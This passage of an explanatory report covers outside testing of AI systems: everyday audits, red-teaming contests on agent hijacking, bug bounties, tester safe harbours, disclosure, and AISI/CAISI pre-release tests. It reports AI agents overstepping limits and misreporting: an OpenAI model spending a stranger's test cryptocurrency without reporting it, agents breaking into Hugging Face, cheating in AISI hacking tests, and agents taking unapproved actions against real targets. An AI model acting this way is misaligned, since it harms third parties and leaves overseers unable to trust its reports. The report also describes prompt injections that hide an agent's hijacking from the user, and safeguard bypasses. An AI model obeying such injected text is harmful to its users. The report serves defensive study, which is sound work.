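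## What can users and outside researchers find?

Security professionals found the malicious skills on ClawHub and the flaws in Agentforce. But an AI system usually has far more users than professional testers, and users find faults too. Some notice a fault while using a product for something else. Others join organised public tests, or look for flaws to earn a reward from the owner, called a bug bounty. Business customers check a supplier before they build its model into their own service. Nearly all of these people have only black-box access.

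### Faults noticed in ordinary use

A researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague. The call software had failed to recognise the colleague's face and erased him from the picture. Twitter then automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland. Other users tested the cropping software with their own pictures, and many concluded that it favoured white faces. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people were using it in ways its testers had not expected.

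*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain the practice in its title, in which people detect, investigate and make sense of a system's faults while using it. Such an audit has up to four phases. Someone notices a problem and tells others about it, the group proposes explanations and tests them, and ideally the company fixes the fault. The testing matters because one bad crop could be an accident. Twitter's users posted counter-evidence as well as evidence, which made their case more convincing than complaints alone would have been.

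Many user-driven audits stop before the last phase. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some have led large companies to change an algorithm or stop using it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes how Twitter published its image-cropping code and offered cash prizes at the 2021 DEF CON hacker convention to people who could demonstrate bias in it.

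Companies can miss such faults even when they look hard. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A tester who has never been inside a mosque may not think to try a picture of one.

In 2022, Lam and colleagues proposed end-user audits, in which people without technical training lead an investigation of a whole system, to make this kind of discovery less dependent on luck. Their tool, IndieLabel, helped people audit software that decides whether a comment is toxic. *MonitrLLM* (2026) summarizes their finding that members of a community could lead an investigation on that scale if they had help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and reporting the results. Toxicity suits this approach because whether a word is an insult often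 depends on who is using it, and the people concerned know that better than an engineer does.

Chatbots are harder to audit this way. Anyone could put the same photograph through Twitter's software and compare the crops, but a chatbot that adapts to its user may give two people different answers to the same question. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that current audits, including those that users carry out, can miss harms that arise from personal use. Researchers often only simulate users by typing in prompts. MonitrLLM is meant to improve on this by collecting people's real conversations with chatbots and asking them what they were trying to do and whether it worked. *WeAudit* (2025), a tool for auditing generative AI, is meant to get users' findings to the people who can act on them. Its designers first interviewed or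 observed 11 users and seven industry practitioners to learn what both groups needed.

The user of an agent may not see a fault. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that hijack an agent and keep any sign of this out of its final reply. In one scenario, an agent sorting someone's email marks a message about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but few people will read a long log to check a short summary. A fault can also go unreported without an attacker. According to SecurityWeek, an OpenAI model that had no funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention this in its report.

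Everyday auditing therefore works better for faults that people can see, such as biased or offensive output, than for most of the failures that a security review covers. The bank's customers might not notice a missing payment for weeks, and they could not tell whether a hijacked assistant, a stolen password or a clerk had caused it.

### Public red-teaming events

At organised events, people deliberately look for faults in AI systems. The best-known took place at DEF CON in August 2023, with support from the White House. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the companies whose models were tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability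 AI.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' report quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. That is only about eight conversations per person, or about 100 for each combination of model and topic.

One of the report's main findings was that the chatbots were "rather hard to trick", as ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* puts it. According to CyberScoop, however, the event showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Both could be true, since a model that resists most visitors for a few minutes each can still have serious flaws. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped organise the event and published the report, regarded public red teaming as a useful barometer but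 no substitute for other measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). One limit was that the event covered only text, not images, audio or video.

Participants in the follow-up looked for major flaws in a model instead of single successful tricks, as one winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes two exercises from late 2024. NIST's pilot was open to residents of the whole United States, and Singapore's government ran a challenge on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. An American company would struggle to cover that range of languages with its own staff.

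*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest AI agent security contest with published results, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for instance by leaking private data or making forbidden transactions. They succeeded more than 62,000 times. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and prizes totalled $171,800. The UK's AISI and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and AISI experts were available to settle appeals against the automated judging.

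Every model failed repeatedly at every type of task in the contest. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked an agent directly in the chat. They succeeded in 27.1% when they planted hostile text in material the agent would read, which is the greater concern for the bank.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, held another in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues report that its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between these rates and the earlier ones does not show that agents had become safer, because the settings were different and the second contest counted individual attempts instead of sessions.

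The rates also do not predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger, and Gray Swan asked suppliers to switch off their additional filters. A real attacker would usually find it harder. But even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 settings, and a widely used agent may read thousands of outside messages a day. NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse the results, values such contests partly for the data they provide for designing later security tests.

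All of those models are now about a year old. Gray Swan repeated the contest several times in 2026 and opened its biggest yet on 20 October, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, an American developer, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Gray Swan does not appear to have published the results yet.

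Fewer people can now do this work. Kahn reports that the best tester on Gray Swan's original platform, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Even the stronger models could usually be tricked within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the pool of able and willing testers has shrunk. He still thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become competent without years of practice. He has a commercial interest in recruiting testers, but the company's new training exercises for beginners suggest it takes the shortage seriously.

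### What bug bounties pay for

A contest ends after a few weeks, while a bounty can stay open for years. The autumn contest served as a short bounty for the companies that sponsored it. OpenAI runs three relevant programmes.

| Programme | Who pays | What earns a reward | Largest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | OpenAI | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
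| Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI | Reliable hijacking of agents, some other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch | The public |
| Bio Bounty | OpenAI | One method that defeats a whole set of biology safeguards | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Gray Swan's autumn contest | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Reflection AI | Hijacking of agents in test environments | A share of $300,000 | The public |

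OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, to a maximum of $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) gives $30,000 as the limit for an ordinary critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT. Under the limit Quinn reported when the safety programme launched in March, someone who hijacked an OpenAI agent and made it leak a user's data could earn at most a quarter of the top reward for a critical flaw in ordinary software, though the victim might well consider the two equally bad.

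OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The company gives the example of a jailbreak that only makes the model rude or gets it to repeat what a search engine would find. The exclusion is understandable, because such reports could overwhelm the staff who read them. OpenAI handles more dangerous cases through private campaigns. In July it made its biology campaign a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

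To qualify for OpenAI's safety programme, a hijacking must also work at least half the time. The rule saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but attackers can try repeatedly. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. Many of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so a rule like this probably excludes some real weaknesses.

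Outsiders learn little about the results of these programmes. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 209 reports between April 2023 and March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later the total was 409, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*. Particle News is an aggregator, but if its figure is right, the yearly number of rewarded reports roughly doubled. That could mean that OpenAI's products had more flaws, that more people were looking for them, or only that OpenAI had more products.

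Under a policy from November 2025, OpenAI (2025) also publishes records of technical security flaws that outsiders report. These records give customers much more information than a total does. By contrast, the biology programme's confidentiality agreement prevents the spread of dangerous methods but could also keep the public from learning that somebody had won. OpenAI could publish the number of winners without revealing their methods.

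Owners can also change which reports they accept and reward. SecurityWeek reports that Google is restructuring its rewards around complex memory safety flaws, which are errors in how programs use a computer's memory. Google has also temporarily stopped taking reports about products through its programme for open-source software. Neither change is specific to AI, but an owner can withdraw a bounty, so customers can't count on it as a permanent check. Testers also take legal risks, even when they mean to help.

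### What business customers can check

Before the bank signs a contract, it will probably send the AI company a security questionnaire. This asks, for example, who can read customers' conversations, how long the company keeps them, which subcontractors handle them, and how soon it reports a break-in. Questionnaires are cheap, and the bank learns something useful if a supplier cannot say who has access to the data. But the supplier writes the answers itself, and they can be out of date, incomplete or too vague to check.

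Some answers are also less reassuring than they sound. If the AI company replies that it has hardened its model against thousands of successful attacks, the bank should ask how different those attacks were. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At its weakest, it failed in 19 of 40 test cases, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty cases is a small test, but the copy trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons.

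A contractual right to audit goes further than a questionnaire because it lets the customer, or an auditor acting for it, inspect the supplier's records or premises. Its usefulness depends on how much notice the customer must give, how often it can inspect, which records it can see, and who pays. With a good clause, the bank could use the access records to check the claim that staff cannot read its customers' conversations. It would still be unlikely to see the model's weights, and it might not learn much from them if it did.

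Small customers seldom get such a clause. They usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms because the supplier would barely notice losing them. A shop with six employees also has nobody to send on a visit. Suppliers can fairly object that if 10,000 business customers each sent someone for two days a year, about 80 visits would be under way every working day, and each visitor would be a new risk to other customers' data.

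Suppliers therefore tend to offer all their customers the same evidence, such as a certificate or a summary of an outside audit. This makes sense if the customers can read the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes how this went wrong with HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates and hired a firm to audit its product. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and readers had to accept a confidentiality agreement to see the final report. A customer that cannot see the report should at least ask what the auditor examined and when, and whether the product has changed since.

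The most useful check is often one the customer runs itself. Only the bank can test the assistant with its real instructions, payment tool and limits, and it can do so without the AI company's secrets. Dziemian and colleagues have published the testing software from their contest, without most of the attacks, so a business with programmers could adapt it. A business without programmers is better off limiting what the assistant may do.

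### Do many users make up for shallow access?

Some advocates of public testing hope that many outsiders can find what a few insiders with full access would miss. This hope has good support when the problem depends on context. The captioning team had every technical advantage over its users but did not know what users would photograph. The bank's customers will write in more languages and about stranger problems than its testers will think of.

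Outsiders can also compare competing products. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. This suggests that different companies' models share some underlying weakness, which a company testing only its own model would have had trouble discovering.

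However, a few people may make most of the attempts, even in a large crowd. In the same contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The result is closer to what 50 specialists would find than to what 464 varied users would. Paying more people to take part does not necessarily help. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools for teachers in Hawaii, notes that hired crowdworkers may not be the most productive auditors. A hospital or school would probably learn more from a dozen of its own staff than from a thousand strangers.

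Many reports can also describe the same flaw. Gray Swan removed exact copies from its data, but one participant was responsible for 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 settings. Counting each success as a separate problem would give a total of 63 when there may have been only one. The repetition showed how widely the weakness applied, but a company that receives thousands of such reports has to pay someone to sort them.

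Adding more users does little to reveal why a model is vulnerable. To find out why some models resisted attacks so much better than others, Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with its score on a hard science test. They found only a weak link, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that the way each company trains its models matters more. This is a reasonable guess, but the contest could not test it because participants saw the models' 272,000 replies and not how the models were trained.

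## What protects outsiders who test a system and report its flaws?

The people who attacked agents in Gray Swan's contests had the organisers' permission. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot on their own initiative usually doesn't, and a prompt that wins a prize in a contest may break the chatbot's terms of service. The tester could lose their account, be sued or, in the worst case, face criminal charges.

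### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk for testers is losing their accounts. AI companies forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which is what testers have to try to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its pictures plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

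The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who picked milder problems, or worked on text because images were more likely to cause trouble. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

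The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. It is unclear when tricking a model would count. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI made a similar argument, alleging that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a researcher, and most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from ordinary computer security and social media.

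The same law also carries criminal penalties. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department's definition of such research covers the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who gets the bank's assistant to leak data fits that definition better than one who gets it to give racist answers. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in January 2026 that the wording did not necessarily cover all AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

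### The 2024 copyright ruling

Outside testers also face a risk under American copyright law, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, it turned down an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports.

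Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, agreed that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but she thought the harms researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* adds that she considered the issue better suited to legislators or another agency. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government body that advises on these requests, had supported an exemption, but the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full.

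Perlmutter's objection was reasonable, because an exemption from copyright law would not have required Midjourney to reopen anyone's account. However, the ruling did not settle whether getting around a chatbot's safeguards can violate Section 1201. A tester who wants certainty still needs a promise from the owner, at least until the next round of exemptions, due in 2027.

### The proposal for two safe harbours

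Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

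A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts to avoid suspending researchers, and it would offer them an appeal and reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake. The company could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

Researchers would owe the same duties under both promises. They could test only the systems the company had listed, and could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. A tester who came across a stranger's conversation would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. Researchers would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

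Criminals might claim the same protection. If a company caught someone extracting instructions for a weapon, that person could say it was only research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who used it to hurt somebody, would have broken the rules and could not rely on the promise in court.

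This answers the objection well for lawsuits, because a court can examine all the facts afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide while the suspicious requests are arriving, when a careful tester and a criminal can look identical. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension. The first option would suit academics, but the Melbourne lawyer who was the best tester on Gray Swan's original platform might have had nobody to vouch for them.

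Neither promise would prevent a criminal prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and only governments can protect testers there.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds hidden text that hijacks the model behind the bank's assistant and also works on two rival models. Coordinated disclosure is meant to let the owners fix the flaw before criminals learn about it. The researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes after an agreed time.

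Outsiders who find a flaw may first struggle to learn where to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for such reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experienced AI researchers often did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper also compares 12 existing reporting systems and introduces a tool that can send a single report to many recipients.

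In the tool, also called FLARE-AI, the researcher first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Here the researcher would answer no, yes and no.

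Next the researcher describes the flaw. Owners told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product the researcher used to access it, and the researcher's location. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name. But long forms discourage people, and forms in the 12 reporting systems ranged from seven to 53 fields. FLARE-AI's form requires six fields and offers up to 30.

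The researcher can then download the report or have the tool send it to the three owners and to a coordination body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long experience with software flaws. Each owner tries to reproduce the hijacking. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days. If the flaw is real, the owner may add a filter, retrain the model or warn its customers, and then agree on a publication date with the researcher.

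FLARE-AI's designers tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found. The tool can't make an owner respond, and nobody has yet measured whether it gets more flaws reported or fixed.

### When several models share a flaw

Ordinary software flaws can also affect many companies, because programmers reuse each other's code. But such a flaw usually sits in identifiable lines of code, so the code's maintainers can write one repair, and everyone who uses the code can install that repair and check that they have the new version.

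The hijacking in this example can't be fixed by repairing shared code, because each of the three models learned its weakness in its own training. Each owner has to find its own remedy. The only way to learn which other models are vulnerable is to try the attack on each of them. Attacks that beat the most resistant model in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest often worked on the others too, so a researcher who finds such a flaw in one model should suspect that others have it.

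If the first owner finishes its fix in two weeks and the researcher then publishes, criminals can use the attack on the other two models. If everyone waits for the slowest owner, customers of all three go without a warning that might have led the bank to lower its payment limit. A coordination body can negotiate one publication date for everyone, but only if it knows about all the owners.

At present, researchers mostly have to notify each affected company themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company. OpenAI shares reports only within the company and with "relevant partners". Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that a central body could label each report with the affected models,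 so that Meta, for example, would automatically receive reports about a Llama model.

Competition law may discourage companies from cooperating more closely. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses an American bill meant to remove this obstacle for legitimate AI security work.

### What testers could rely on in 2026

HackerOne launched a legal safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers of their AI systems or report them to the authorities, even if the testers bypassed technical protections. They also exempt the research from terms of service that would restrict it. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so it could protect a tester who looks for racist answers.

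The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, the bank could not sue someone for testing its assistant, but the AI company behind the model still could.

HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, applies by default to every new programme on HackerOne, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne does not appear to have published a list of organisations that have done so, so testers have to check each company's page for a badge. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic as a customer, but this does not show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour.

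Anthropic's policy, last updated in February 2025, is narrower. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research into ordinary security flaws, but the policy excludes red teaming of its models. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, though the policy does not clearly extend the legal promise to the people who send them. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, which Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their proposal by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous.

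| Protection | Lawsuits by the owner | Criminal charges | Account bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | None | Covers good-faith security research; unclear for other AI research | None |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Adopters promise not to sue | Adopters promise not to report the tester | Adopters waive terms that forbid testing, but do not mention suspensions |
| Anthropic's policy | No legal action over ordinary security research that it judges to be in good faith | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
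| The 2024 proposal | Owners would promise not to sue | Would need action by governments | Owners would try not to suspend testers, and would hear appeals |

Other companies vary widely in which reports they accept. Piao and colleagues found that, among policies that took a position on each problem, 71% accepted reports of hijacking through hostile text, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

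Some owners now place fewer restrictions on vetted security professionals. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic merged its schemes into three levels of access. This resembles a technical safe harbour, but it mainly helps people who use a model to find flaws in other software, and Anthropic decides who gets access.

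Anthropic also finds flaws in other people's software, and seems to hold those suppliers to stricter disclosure terms than it accepts for itself. In November 2026 it cut the time it waits before publishing such flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). People who find a flaw in Anthropic's systems must wait for the company's written notice before they publish, and its policy sets no maximum wait.

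### The CVE catalogue and new state laws

Once a software flaw is public, it usually gets a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Suppliers and customers use the numbers to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA pays for the catalogue. In April 2026, one of its officials said AI companies should be better represented in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

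OpenAI can assign catalogue numbers to flaws in its own products, and Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Anthropic gained the same power on 28 July 2026. But OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, and generally doesn't number flaws on its own servers. The bank therefore can't rely on the catalogue to learn of weaknesses in a model it rents.

The catalogue's managers have focused more on flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign catalogue numbers to these flaws. A person must check each finding, and the AI company must contact the supplier. If the supplier has no numbering arrangement of its own, the AI company can assign a number after 72 hours.

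New state laws have so far done little to protect testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy project Disclose.io, examines ten bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None creates a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. The bills place duties on large developers, so they don't seem to protect people who test the models either. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate researchers. Connecticut's law partly avoids this because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner.

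## What do government technical bodies do when they test a model?

Government testers rarely need a safe harbour, because they have the owners' permission. Companies let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Neither body can demand this access or stop a company from releasing a model.

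### What AISI and CAISI are

Britain launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its aim, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to keep progress in AI from surprising the country or the world. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employed a single AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers.

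CAISI is part of NIST and also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It is now the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary agreements with companies. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public reporting of test results. The European AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over the same companies.

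Open-weight models are an exception because a government can download them like anyone else. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

### How a pre-release test works

Suppose the AI company behind the bank's assistant has a new model almost ready and has agreed to let AISI test it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how such a test works, though some details have probably changed since.

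Before AISI sees the model, its staff design the experiments, decide how to score them and draft the report with the results left blank. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards and saves time when the release is only weeks away. AISI also uses code names for the company and the exercise, and shares information only with a named list of staff.

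The company then provides the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks some of the usual safeguards. AISI also wants to be able to switch filters on and off, give the model extra training, and talk to the company's own testers. It may ask the company not to log the tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its next model on them.

The quickest tests are automated. The model answers sets of questions, or works as an agent on "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the model does surprisingly well in a worrying area, specialists spend another week or two attacking it by hand. The most serious cases can take several more weeks and may include an experiment that compares people who have the model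 with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

AISI reports to the company before the release. If the testers have found a way around a safeguard, the company can change the safeguard and let them try again. The public may later read a summary in the company's system card or on AISI's website, or may hear nothing. AISI has good reason to keep the most dangerous details private.

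A company cannot treat a good result as certification that its model is safe. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to give confident assurance of a system's safety. It was also considering whether to do most of its testing on an earlier, similar model. This would make deadlines easier to meet, but the results would be for a model that customers never use.

### What the two bodies found in 2025

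In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, and tested it again after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the result.

CAISI found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then found that an attacker who also hijacked the agent could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

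Conventional security specialists might have dismissed these flaws as harmless, and people who tested only the model would probably have missed them. CAISI's team had expertise in both security and model testing. Of the government findings, this one matters most to a customer like the bank, because its assistant reads strangers' messages and acts on its customers' behalf.

AISI worked with OpenAI on a different problem, the safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025 the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the account bans that would have interrupted the testers. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws, and in response OpenAI repaired the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained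 some of its filters.

By the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get around safeguards on a wide range of requests. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers could see the filters' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close each attack came to succeeding. They found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched some of them and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured the safeguards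 instead of patching them.

Almost all of this information comes from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the companies' own accounts. Still, a company is very unlikely to invent a report that it had to rebuild its safeguards, so the cases are good evidence that expert testers with deep access find flaws that owners miss. But the accounts describe flaws that the companies had fixed or were working on, not how many serious ones remained, so they provide little evidence of how secure the products were afterwards.

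### The Mythos tests

Early in 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could use it as a weapon. Such a warning is also good advertising. Anthropic restricted access to the model, so most people could not check the claim, but AISI could.

On 13 April AISI (2026) published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model continued the trend of improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and did significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. These results supported Anthropic's warning. AISI's *Blog* (2026) reports that within a few weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. According to a trade blog post, Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, by 13 May Mythos had also become the first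 model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

After two years of testing, AISI found that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection varied between companies, so "vulnerable" can mean that a safeguard fails almost at once or that it takes experts weeks to beat. AISI published its trends report in December 2025, and two months later it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The bank should therefore keep its payment limit whatever the owner's test results are.

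### AISI's own incident

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Four days later, agents in one of AISI's tests began targeting real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the owners' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

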